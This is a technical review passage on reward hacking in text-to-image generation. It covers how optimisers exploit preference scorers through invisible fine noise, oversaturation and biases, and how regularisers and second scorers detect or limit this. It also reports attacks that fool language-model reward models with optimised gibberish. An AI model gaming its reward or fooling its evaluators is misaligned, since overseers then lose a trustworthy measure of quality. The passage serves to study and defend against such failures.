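
If the original is 1,024 pixels wide, 112 cycles across its width means one cycle every 9.1 pixels. Proper shrinking smooths the image first, which removes every finer pattern. Noise that changes from pixel to pixel has power at all frequencies, so smoothing removes most of it but not all. The table shows what remains of random noise with a strength of 8 brightness steps, assuming an ideal smoothing filter.

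| Original width in pixels | Finest surviving pattern, pixels per cycle | Noise left with smoothing | Noise left without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.6 | 3.5 steps | 8 steps |
| 1,024 | 9.1 | 1.8 steps | 8 steps |
| 2,048 | 18.3 | 0.9 steps | 8 steps |

Without smoothing, the program shrinks the image by picking one pixel at each of 224 evenly spaced positions along each row and column. Noise keeps its full strength, and regular patterns change into different ones. For example, faint stripes with 230 cycles across a 1,024-pixel image repeat about every 4.5 pixels. From one chosen pixel to the next, the stripes advance by 230/224 of a cycle, which looks the same as an advance of 6/224. The scorer therefore receives an image with six broad bands that a person looking at the original would not see.

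Real programs often fall between these extremes. Basic bilinear resizing, for example, blends the four pixels nearest each position. When the width shrinks from 1,024 to 224, each new pixel replaces about 21 old ones, so most of the original pixels have no effect on the score. Because only some software smooths by default, a scorer can give the same image different scores in two programs, and a developer may train with one and test with the other.

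Even if the image is smoothed properly before being shrunk for the scorer, optimising for the score may indirectly add fine noise that the scorer can't detect. SDXL represents a 1,024-pixel image as a 128-by-128 grid of latents, which can hold at most 64 cycles across. Variation from one latent to the next is therefore coarse enough to survive the shrinking and affect the score. The decoder expands each latent into an area about eight pixels wide and adds finer texture. An optimiser that changes the latents to gain from the coarse variation can produce fine texture as a side effect.

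### What a patch grid may add

A vision transformer first cuts the image into equal squares, called patches, and applies the same weights to each. One common version of CLIP uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image has 16 patches along each side and 256 in total.

A pattern that repeats every 14 pixels (16 cycles across the image) looks identical in every patch, so it changes all 256 patch representations in the same way. If the later layers combine the patches, these changes can add up. The same happens at multiples of 16 cycles, up to the limit of 112. At other frequencies, the pattern falls differently on neighbouring patches, and some of its effects may cancel. A scorer could therefore have narrow peaks of sensitivity at multiples of 16 cycles, which an average over wide frequency bands would hide.

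That follows from the design, but I found no measurement of such peaks in a preference scorer. The available results for vision transformers are mixed. Krishnamachari and colleagues found sensitivity at middle and high frequencies, whereas *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) cites work showing that transformers weaken high-frequency signals from layer to layer and convolutional networks strengthen them. Both can be true, because P_k is a share of the total and the signals that Bu and colleagues discuss are patterns inside the network. A fine pattern in the image can also become a smooth internal signal when the first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers.

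### Why only ImageReward?

When Li and colleagues trained generators on four scorers, only ImageReward led to high-frequency noise. All four scorers shrink images, divide them into patches and were trained on images with weak high frequencies. These shared features may make fine noise possible, but they can't explain why it appeared with only one scorer.

The lack of noisy images in preference data doesn't explain the noise either. CLIPScore wasn't trained on preferences, so annotators never taught it to penalise noise, yet its student's images didn't become noisy.

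The remaining explanations are specific to ImageReward. According to *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), BLIP encodes the image and text, cross-attention combines them, and a small network turns the result into a score. The other three scorers use the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the text, which has a maximum. ImageReward's final network has no built-in limit, so fine noise might keep raising its score for longer. ImageReward also learned from far fewer comparisons than PickScore or HPSv2, which could have left it with more errors.

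The difference in backbone seems the more likely of these causes, because CLIPScore avoided the noise without being trained on any comparisons. But ImageReward differs from the others in its backbone, final network and training data, so we can't tell from one scorer which difference matters. The resizing code may also have differed. A stronger influence from ImageReward's score is a less likely cause, because the other three produced no noise even when Li and colleagues gave the reward an extremely large weight.

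HPSv2.1 and PickScore instead produced overall colour shifts, which are about as low-frequency as a change can be. This doesn't fit a general rule that scorers push generators towards high frequencies.

Fine noise did appear with PickScore under noise optimisation, so PickScore's own sensitivity can't be the only cause. The generator and the optimisation method also affect which parts of the reward gradient reach the image.

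## Is every inflated score an adversarial example, and how can one tell?

Not every inflated score is an adversarial example. When a generator trained on HPS makes its colours far too strong, the change is obvious, and the developer wanted better pictures, not to fool the scorer. Such reward hacking is still related to adversarial examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat adversarial examples as one case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

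Telling them apart matters in practice because a defence against one won't stop the other. For example, a penalty for strong colours, meant to stop a generator from oversaturating its images, won't stop invisible noise.

### How the two searches differ

| | Attack on a classifier | Optimisation against an image scorer |
|---|---|---|
| What the search maximises | the classifier's error, or the probability of a chosen wrong label | the score |
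| What limits the change | usually a budget around an original image | what the generator can produce, sometimes with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour |
| Who searches | someone trying to cause a mistake | a developer trying to improve the images |
| What counts as the right answer | the original image's label | human judgement of the new image |

Gilmer and colleagues list five limits that an attacker might face. The tightest lets the attacker change a given image only in ways that nobody can detect. Looser limits allow visible changes that preserve the content, any image that looks genuine, or any image that contains a required subject. The loosest lets the attacker submit anything. Most of the classifier experiments described so far used a limit close to the tightest. Training a generator is much closer to the loosest, because there is no original image to stay near and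 the scorer is often the only check on whether the picture matches the prompt.

The lack of a correct label for each image is a bigger problem. In a classifier attack, a researcher can assume that a tiny change leaves a cat a cat, so any new label must be wrong. That assumption doesn't help when the change to a picture is large, because the change may have improved it enough to justify the higher score. Scores also have no boundary like the one between "cat" and "dog" to mark where an error begins. To say that a score is wrong, one needs a second measure of quality that one trusts more.

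### When does a high score count as a failure?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give a criterion of this kind. They worked on reward models for text, but the definition carries over to images. In its looser form, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of outputs that the attacked model ranks one way and the trusted score ranks the other way. Two similar outputs can meet that condition by chance, so there is also a strict form:

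z(attacked score) > 0 and z(trusted score) < −1.96

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average for the starting model's ordinary outputs. The output must score above average on the attacked model and far below average on the trusted score. Bukharin and colleagues describe the cut-off as the bottom 5% of ordinary outputs, though for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5%.

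Suppose a generator's ordinary images average 22 on a scorer and 6 out of 10 with human raters, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The looser of the two forms compares each image with an average one.

| Image | Scorer | Human raters | Looser form | Strict form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image | 22 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Same image with an invisible change | 25 | 6.0 | no | no |
| Oversaturated image | 25 | 5.2 | yes | no |
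| Image ruined by noise | 25 | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| Better composition | 25 | 7.5 | no | no |

Neither form of the criterion detects the invisible change, even though it is the clearest adversarial example in the table. The criterion detects bad outputs with good scores, and an invisible change leaves the output as good as it was. To detect it, one has to compare the gains in score and human rating from the same starting image. Here the score rises by three standard deviations and the human rating doesn't change.

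Bukharin and colleagues' results also show that a response can have an inflated score and still be good. They over-optimised a language model by training it on a reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. On test prompts, 7.6% of its responses met the looser criterion and only 1.3% met the strict one. Most of the responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. A language model trained specifically to find failures met both criteria every time. The gap was smaller when people judged the outputs for three leading reward models, with over-optimisation meeting the looser criterion in 18% to 24% of cases and the deliberate attack in 79% to 100%.

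Text reward models can give high scores to outputs that no reader would accept. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a top-ranked reward model gave optimised gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so strangeness alone didn't produce the high score. The search that found the optimised gibberish used only the model's scores, not its gradients.

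An invisible change that raises an image scorer's output is the closest match to an attack on a classifier. The bounded perturbation tests on related models show that such changes exist. Two other failures do not require a hidden pattern.

### Visible flaws and styles that raise the score

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. The first three were HPS, Grounding DINO (an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present) and ORM (a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt). The fourth combined HPS with the detector.

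Each run mainly improved the measures closest to its own reward. The generator trained on HPS produced oversaturated images, and its measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM gave simple scenes centred on the requested object, with lower HPS and aesthetic scores. The combined run was steadier, but its images were still oversaturated. PickScore didn't rise consistently in any of the four runs.

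Under every reward, some images contained distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues' measure of such flaws showed no meaningful improvement during training, so the rewards failed to remove them. This doesn't show that the rewards encouraged the flaws, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the universal pattern of reward hacking that Hong and colleagues describe.

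The 202 pairs of clean and flawed images help to separate these possibilities. HPS was close to chance, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so neither penalises or rewards flaws much. More worryingly, the LAION aesthetic predictor scored the clean image higher in only 84 pairs, and the quality metric MANIQA did so in only 80. The expected count by chance is 101, and chance does not easily explain results this far below it. Both models may be rewarding something that tends to accompany the flaws, such as busier scenes.

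Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure starts with a simple question, runs it on about 200 labelled images, and collects the mistakes. A language model then generates possible reasons for the mistakes and rewrites the question. The procedure keeps the versions that best predict the labels and repeats these steps. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

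ArtifactReward rated the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, with two ties, compared with 133 for ImageReward. If the tuning images overlap with those pairs, the 161 figure overstates ArtifactReward's accuracy.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the training. The table gives WISE results for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. WISE is a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images from 0 to 1.

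| Generator and reward | Matches the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7B, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

With the smaller generator, HPS training produced oversaturated images, yet GPT-4o's ratings for aesthetics, realism and prompt matching were all higher than for the originals. With the larger one, aesthetics rose while realism and prompt matching fell, which is a much clearer case of reward hacking. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism for both generators but lowered aesthetics somewhat. Realism also rose when the researchers added ArtifactReward to the other rewards, including an existing mixture of four.

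A model judged the results in these tests, and human raters might have disagreed with it. A generator might also learn to exploit ArtifactReward, which relies on the yes-or-no answers of the same Qwen model that Wang and colleagues fooled with small pixel changes. However, reinforcement learning has no access to the gradients that their attack used.

Some apparent hacking only reflects a scorer's aesthetic bias. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 versions, used a scorer to pick the best and worst, and trained the generator to prefer the best to the worst. They repeated this with different scorers and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 rate the results for brightness, composition and colour.

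BrushNet's images averaged 79, 83 and 81 on the three scales after training with HPSv2, and 74, 75 and 71 after training with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill's images also averaged higher after training with HPSv2, but by about one point or less.

The training data explain part of this. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's dataset. In HPSv2's data, GPT-4 rated the images people chose higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. HPSv2 evidently learned from its annotators to give bright, detailed, colourful images higher scores.

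Yuan and colleagues also say that PickScore favours the opposite, dim and muted images. But differences this close to zero suggest that it scores both kinds about equally, and their ratings compare PickScore only with HPSv2 and an ensemble of scorers, not with the untrained generator. The tendency may be real, since Li and colleagues' distillation experiment produced muted colours with PickScore, but the data don't explain it.

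Rewarding strong colour can help one generator and harm another. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and GPT-4's overall rating of them hardly moved with HPSv2 (from 79.4 to 79.9) but rose to 82.7 with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer pictures, and its rating was slightly higher with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2). So rewarding strong colour is not always an error, but it becomes one when the optimiser adds more colour than people want.

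Other visible changes depart from the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a generator added unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black-and-white one, although the prompt called for black-and-white film.

### Damage that the scorer overlooks

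A scorer can also fail by missing real damage. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four large multimodal models that developers use as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. For the image-generation part, they took 750 prompts, generated a good image for each, and had an image editor introduce a specific error, such as the wrong number of chairs, a shadow pointing towards the light, or a misspelled shop sign. Human reviewers kept the errors that were subtle but deserved a lower score. They set aside harmless edits for a separate test, in which a good judge should treat both images as equal.

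The table gives the range over the four judges, in per cent. "Criteria" means that the instructions named the aspects to assess.

| Way of judging | Missed the damage | Treated harmless edits as equal |
|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 46–55 | 55–68 |
| One image at a time, with criteria | 33–47 | 43–60 |
| Two images side by side | 32–36 | 20–35 |
| Two images side by side, with criteria | 18–26 | 11–19 |
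| One image, with the good image as reference | 22–30 | 30–36 |

When simply told to score one image, the judges gave the damaged image the same score about half the time. Comparing two images worked much better, but it also led the judges to pick a winner when both images were equally good. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation without lowering the score.

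These rates are for errors that reviewers selected for being subtle, so the rates would be lower for damage in general. Gemini models also produced the images and edits, which may have given the Gemini judge an advantage. Nobody optimised the errors to fool the judges.

Overlooked damage differs from an adversarial example because it doesn't raise the score. Optimisation therefore doesn't favour it, but it can accompany a change that does raise the score. If training makes colours stronger and also distorts hands, and the scorer adds two points for the colours but subtracts nothing for the hands, the score rises by two points.

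### Checking with a second scorer

Cross-scorer evaluation, which checks optimised images with other scorers, is the cheapest way to look for all these failures. As a simple model, suppose that both scorers use the same scale and that each score is the true quality plus some error. After optimisation,

rise in the optimised scorer = rise in quality + rise in shared error + rise in its own error

rise in the second scorer = rise in quality + rise in shared error

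Subtracting the second scorer's score from the optimised scorer's score can reveal an error that only the optimised scorer makes, but it can't distinguish better image quality from an error that both scorers share.

Sometimes that is enough. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the optimised reward and a separate PickScore check rose together early in training, and later PickScore stalled or fell. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator trained to write legible text in its images, which learned to make the text so dominant that it crowded out the rest. A second scorer, UnifiedReward, fell as this happened. *GDRO* uses it to correct the reward r:

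corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

where u is UnifiedReward's combined rating, usually between 3 and 4. An image with full marks for its text (r = 1) gets 1.0 if u is 3.8 and only 0.4 if u is 3.2. But *GDRO* also notes that UnifiedReward follows the trend of the hacking without measuring it precisely.

Disagreement between scorers is most informative when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues trained two text reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses (correlation −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on responses from the deliberate attack. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss a bad response if every reward model rates it highly.

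Image scorers share errors of this kind. When Yuan and colleagues trained on more and more data selected by HPSv2, scores from the LAION predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all rose, while GPT-4's ratings fell in the later stages. They take this as a sign of shared bias. GPT-4's ratings are also imperfect, since they agreed with human raters on 86% of image pairs, only slightly more than HPSv2's 82%.

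*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) gives a more direct demonstration, using faces. The researchers took 100 photographs, used an image editor to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes, and measured how the strength of each edit correlated with the score. Attractiveness was the strongest influence on four scorers, with correlations of 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another preference scorer. The correlation for ImageReward was 0.30. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for plain CLIP or the LAION predictor, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

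The bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used noise optimisation to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and the attractiveness predicted by a separate classifier rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. PickScore and HPSv3 would be poor checks on that result because they are biased in the same direction.

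A second scorer is more useful for checking an inflated score if its backbone and training data differ from the first scorer's. Even then, the two may disagree only because they learned different preferences, as HPSv2 and PickScore did on colour, and their agreement is weak evidence that the pictures have improved.

### Asking people

Human comparison is the closest thing to a trusted score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes two training runs of the generator FLUX.2-dev, one using only PickScore as the reward and the other using only the team's own scorer, which had learned from about 5 million human votes. In both runs the score kept rising while the actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. The team trained their final version with several additional rewards and had it judged on Arena,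 a website where users choose between two unlabelled images. It was rated 69 points above the original generator, which under the usual Elo formula means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons.

Blind voting prevents voters from favouring a known brand, but it doesn't remove their other biases. Ban and colleagues' scorer also learned from Arena votes, so a taste shared by Arena's users could raise both the training reward and the final rating.

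Mannering and colleagues tested such a bias in 47 people, who ranked sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, they tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. In a simulated leaderboard built from these rankings, attractive generated faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have called a face attractive because the photograph looked better.

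A scorer that favours attractive faces is correct if it is meant to predict which face people will pick, but wrong if it is meant to measure image quality or faithfulness to the prompt. Asking people only "which do you prefer?" would not reveal the error.

To identify an invisible change, evaluators can ask people whether they see any difference between the images before and after optimisation, as in the human experiment on quality metrics. If people see a difference, asking which image is better and which matches the prompt separates a real improvement from a visible flaw. A quick overall vote may miss some damage, so evaluators also need to ask targeted questions, such as whether the hands look right.

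Comparing an image with the original generator's output can also help. Ban and colleagues noticed that training pushed FLUX.2-dev towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. Excessive realism is hard to judge from a single image, so they had a multimodal model compare each image with the original generator's image for the same prompt, showing the pair in both orders. A single image was enough to identify garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested.

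### Looking at the frequency spectrum

If fine noise is raising the score, the images should have extra power at high frequencies. A developer could compare the spectra of images generated before and after training, using the same prompts and the same sampler, since some samplers leave noise themselves. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably this comparison detects exploitation of the scorer.

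Gilmer and colleagues note that statistical tests can easily detect adversarial examples for classifiers if the attacker has to choose a method before seeing the test. Many of these detectors failed once attackers could adapt to them. Training a generator only on a preference scorer doesn't reward it for evading a spectrum test, so the test might work well. If a developer adds the test to the reward, training will also favour changes that pass it.

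Most of the other failures can't be identified from the spectrum. An overall colour shift adds no fine detail, and an extra finger barely alters the balance between frequencies. Fur, grass and sharper focus add high-frequency power, but people may want them in the image. Even when an image gains fine detail and its score rises, the detail may be a side effect of the change that raised the score.

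A more direct check is to remove the fine detail and score the image again. Removing it from any picture may lower the score, so an ordinary image needs the same treatment:

gain from fine detail = [r(optimised) − r(optimised, filtered)] − [r(ordinary) − r(ordinary, filtered)]

Suppose optimisation raises an image's score from 22 to 25, and filtering then lowers the optimised image to 23 and the ordinary one to 21.5. Filtering removes 2 points from the first and 0.5 from the second, so fine detail accounts for about 1.5 of the 3 points gained. People would still have to judge whether that detail made the picture better, and the result could depend on how the filter treats edges. The PickScore runs with visible noise lacked this check. Sharpness, which measures how much a small change can move the score, could help to choose which images to check first.

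## Can limits on the optimiser prevent the exploitation?

Limits on the optimiser can prevent some of the damage, but the evidence so far suggests that they do so largely by keeping the score from rising very far. They restrict the search without correcting the scorer's errors.

### Keeping the noise ordinary

Tang and colleagues designed their regulariser to keep the optimised noise similar to the noise the generator learned to denoise. It tests whether the noise still looks like standard Gaussian noise, whose values are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

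The test cuts the noise into m short vectors of k values each, usually pairs, and calculates two quantities:

a = length of the average vector

b = size of [average of (vector × its transpose) − identity matrix]

For pairs, the average in b is a two-by-two table of the average squares and the average product of the two values. In Gaussian noise the squares average about 1 and the products about 0, so b is close to 0, and so is a. A standard inequality then limits how often Gaussian noise would give a value of a this large. The probability is below

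p₁ = 2 · exp(−m·a² / 2k)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. A similar formula turns b into p₂.

The test is very sensitive. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses roughly 800,000 noise values, which form 400,000 pairs. Ordinary noise gives an a of about 0.002, for which p₁ is 1. If a drifts to 0.01, p₁ falls to 0.00009. A vector of zeros fails even more clearly. It has the highest probability density of any noise vector, but random sampling would practically never produce it, because the squares of its values average 0 instead of 1.

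The regularised objective is

maximise over z: r(M(z)) + γ · average of (log p₁ + log p₂)

where r is the scorer, M is the generator and γ sets the weight of the penalty. Shuffled Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so the average runs over random reorderings of the values.

Tang and colleagues tested the regulariser on prompts for black animals while rewarding brightness, and on prompts for white animals while rewarding darkness. It slowed the optimisation slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout. At the same brightness, the animals were more likely to have the right colour. With the LAION aesthetic score as the reward, the regulariser also stopped the images' HPSv2 and PickScore ratings from falling.

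With the regulariser in place, the average PickScore still rose from 21.11 to 25.13, while ten minutes of best-of-n sampling reached only 22.09. Tang and colleagues say they aimed the regulariser at images outside the generator's normal range, not at shortcuts in the scorer. Noise can pass the test and still produce an image that the scorer overrates. The shuffling also breaks up any spatial pattern before the test, so the test mainly constrains the overall mean and variance. With 800,000 values to adjust, the optimiser still has a lot of freedom.

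Ye and colleagues later reported that the regulariser does not eliminate reward hacking, citing the four PickScore runs that ended in unnatural fine noise. They don't say how strongly they applied it, so a larger γ might have helped. But in *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) saw similar failures with the regulariser on. Rewarding dark images produced almost completely black ones, in one case without the white cat the prompt had asked for. When they rewarded the aesthetic score, a prompt for a fly produced a high-scoring picture with no fly.

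### Checking the noise's spectrum

Noise can have the right mean and variance and still contain a pattern. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) shows that such patterns spoil the images FLUX generates, and adds a test based on the Fourier transform.

For Gaussian noise with D values, the strength of each wave divided by √D averages about 0.89, though individual waves vary a lot. The penalty is

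average over groups of 16 waves of | group's average strength / √D − 0.875 |

Hwang and colleagues average over groups because pushing every wave to the same strength would make the noise more even than real noise. They add separate penalties for the mean and variance.

They compared regularisers on a one-step version of FLUX, with 500 rounds of noise optimisation. When they maximised the aesthetic score with no regulariser, the images' scores on HPSv2 and ImageReward, which they kept for checking, fell steadily. The new regulariser led to higher scores than Tang and colleagues' did on all three scorers, but no people rated the images.

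This spectral penalty can't detect fine noise in the picture, because Hwang and colleagues also shuffle the values before the Fourier transform. A high frequency in the shuffled list therefore doesn't correspond to fine detail in the image. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and after shuffling its spectrum looks much like that of random noise. In one demonstration the regulariser still turned a checkerboard into noise that gave a clean picture, probably because each new shuffle pushes the values in different random directions. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a low penalty does not guarantee Gaussian noise.

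### Limiting the images instead of the noise

Zhai and colleagues argue that no restriction on the noise is enough, because two noises can be close together and still give very different images. Their proof replaces the generator with a simple chain of T steps:

x(t − 1) = θ · x(t) + fresh noise with variance σ²

The chain starts from z, so its average output is θ^T · z. They then compare the outputs from two starting points using the KL divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical:

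KL = (z₁ − z₂)² · θ^(2T) · (θ² − 1) / [2σ² · (θ^(2T) − 1)]

With σ = 1 and many steps, the coefficient of (z₁ − z₂)² is about 1.5 for θ = 2 and 49.5 for θ = 10. It has no upper limit, because θ can be arbitrarily large.

This result is weak because it shows only that no single limit on distance would work for every conceivable generator. For any particular θ, the outputs still converge as the starting points do, and the proof does not establish how sensitive Stable Diffusion is. Tang and colleagues' regulariser also did not require the noise to stay near its starting point. Zhai and colleagues' sample pictures, in which tiny changes to the noise produce markedly different images, support their claim better.

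Their method, MIRA, penalises changes in the images directly:

maximise over z: r(image) − β · KL(images from z, images from the original noise z₀)

Nobody can compute this KL divergence for real images, so MIRA substitutes a sum over the denoising steps:

sum of σ_t² · ( |s(x_t from z₀)|² − |s(x_t from z)|² )

Here s is the generator's estimate of the direction that would make the unfinished image more probable, and σ_t reflects the amount of noise at that step. The substitute compares only two totals, so two very different images could have a penalty of zero. It can also be negative, unlike a true KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they saw to sampling error and leave the accuracy of the approximation to later work.

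In a study, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images to those from regularised noise optimisation in 80.3% of comparisons when both methods had maximised the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With SDXL and HPSv2, the figure fell to 55.75%.

But MIRA raised the average aesthetic score only from 5.37 to 5.65, compared with 9.04 for regularised noise optimisation. Choosing the best of 50 images reached 6.11 in a third of the time. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA and best-of-50 equal time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA on 24 of 45 prompts, which is no better than chance. It preferred MIRA on only 17 of 45 against a method that steers eight candidate images through denoising together.

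So the 80% result may mostly show that light optimisation beats heavy optimisation. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, regularised noise optimisation brought the aesthetic score to 5.75 after one minute. Images from about that point would be the natural comparison for MIRA, but the volunteers saw images from the full run.

### Why fine noise in the input matters less

In Spectral Evolution Search, Ye and colleagues search only over coarse patterns in the starting noise, because the generator responds more strongly to coarse changes than to fine ones, as an outline derivation shows.

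During generation, the unfinished latents are a mixture:

x(t) = α(t) · finished latents + σ(t) · starting noise

As t goes from 0 to 1, α rises from 0 to 1 and σ falls from 1 to 0. Suppose the finished latents have power P at some frequency, while the noise has power 1 at every frequency. Early on, noise dominates at that frequency and an ideal denoiser removes most of what is there, so a small change to the starting noise shrinks in proportion to σ. Once the image dominates, the denoiser keeps what is there, and the change grows in proportion to α. The switch comes when the image and the noise have equal power, which is when σ/α = √P. Multiplying the shrinkage by the growth gives

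final size of the change / initial size = σ/α at the switch = √P

In a simple flow model, α = t and σ = 1 − t. At a coarse frequency with P = 4, the change shrinks to 2/3 of its original size before the switch at t = 1/3, then triples, ending at twice its original size. At a fine frequency with P = 0.04, the change shrinks to 1/6 before the switch at t = 5/6, then grows by only a fifth, ending at 0.2 times its original size.

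Latents, like photographs, have less power at high frequencies, so finer changes have less effect. The derivation assumes an ideal denoiser and treats each frequency separately, but the measurements on SDXL followed the predicted curve closely.

The fine part of the noise still has a noticeable effect. With the exponent measured for SDXL, a tenfold increase in frequency leaves 23% of the effect. In one test, Ye and colleagues searched only the fine part of the noise to raise SDXL's aesthetic score and reached 5.84, compared with 5.22 without any search and 6.49 when they searched the coarse part.

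### Searching only the coarse pattern

Spectral Evolution Search works as follows:

1. Draw ordinary starting noise and apply a wavelet transform. This replaces each two-by-two block with one number for its overall level and three for the differences within it. The same split applied to the grid of levels, four times in all, leaves a coarse grid with 1/256 of the original values. For SDXL, that is 256 numbers out of 65,536, each covering a square 128 pixels wide.
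2. Freeze all the difference values.
3. Draw ten sets of coarse values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Combine each set with the frozen differences, generate the full image and score it.
4. Keep the five best sets found so far, and set the distribution's mean and variance to match theirs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new distribution until the search has scored 200 images, then draw the final noise from it.

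With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average PickScore rose from 20.80 to 22.79. In separate runs, HPSv2 rose from 26.87 to 30.16 and ImageReward from −0.41 to 1.50. The advantage over best-of-n was sometimes small. For example, the best of 200 ordinary images reached 29.92 on HPSv2.

Three experiments now give PickScore results for the same generator. Their prompts differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

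| Method | Experiment | PickScore before | PickScore after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise optimisation with Tang and colleagues' regulariser | Tang and colleagues | 21.11 | 25.13 |
| Noise optimisation with the same regulariser | Zhai and colleagues | 20.39 | 25.57 |
| Spectral Evolution Search | Ye and colleagues | 20.80 | 22.79 |
| Best of 50 images | Zhai and colleagues | 20.39 | 21.37 |
| MIRA | Zhai and colleagues | 20.39 | 21.16 |

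The method with reported image damage raised the score by at least four points, while the gentler methods raised it by two at most.

Freezing the fine noise restricts the starting noise but not the final image, which weakens Ye and colleagues' claim that it physically rules out high-frequency adversarial examples. Changing the coarse noise can make the generator produce gravel where it had produced sky, and the decoder adds its own texture. Their search also uses no gradients, unlike the noise optimisation they compared it with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the frequency limit. Testing whether the limit itself prevents fine noise would require following the gradient within the coarse values only and inspecting the resulting images.

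The method does not prevent low-frequency exploitation, such as a shift in overall colour, because it searches over coarse values. Ye and colleagues checked for exploitation by optimising images for one scorer and measuring them with four others. Their images generally scored higher than those of competing methods on the other scorers too, which they consider compelling evidence of real improvement.

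The cross-scorer tests by Ye and colleagues make an error peculiar to one scorer less likely, but they don't rule out an error that the scorers share. All of the five scorers except ImageReward are built on CLIP. Scorers also share biases learned from people, such as the bias towards attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found. Ruling out a shared error would have required people to compare the images, and Ye and colleagues report no such study.

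### An older version of the problem

Researchers studying the inside of classifiers had found the same noise years earlier. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert looked for images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. When they followed the gradient without restriction, they got images full of meaningless high-frequency patterns, which they suspected were closely related to adversarial examples.

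One remedy was to blur the image slightly at every step or to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. This reduced the noise but also discouraged real edges, which need high frequencies. Another was to shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes kept their effect. A third was to have the optimiser adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixel values, after rescaling the waves to compensate for the weakness of high frequencies in photographs.

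Rescaling an image's frequency components still lets the optimiser produce any image. It changes only the direction of steepest ascent, so the optimiser makes coarse changes first and tends to end up with a different image. This is a weaker limit than freezing the high-frequency components.

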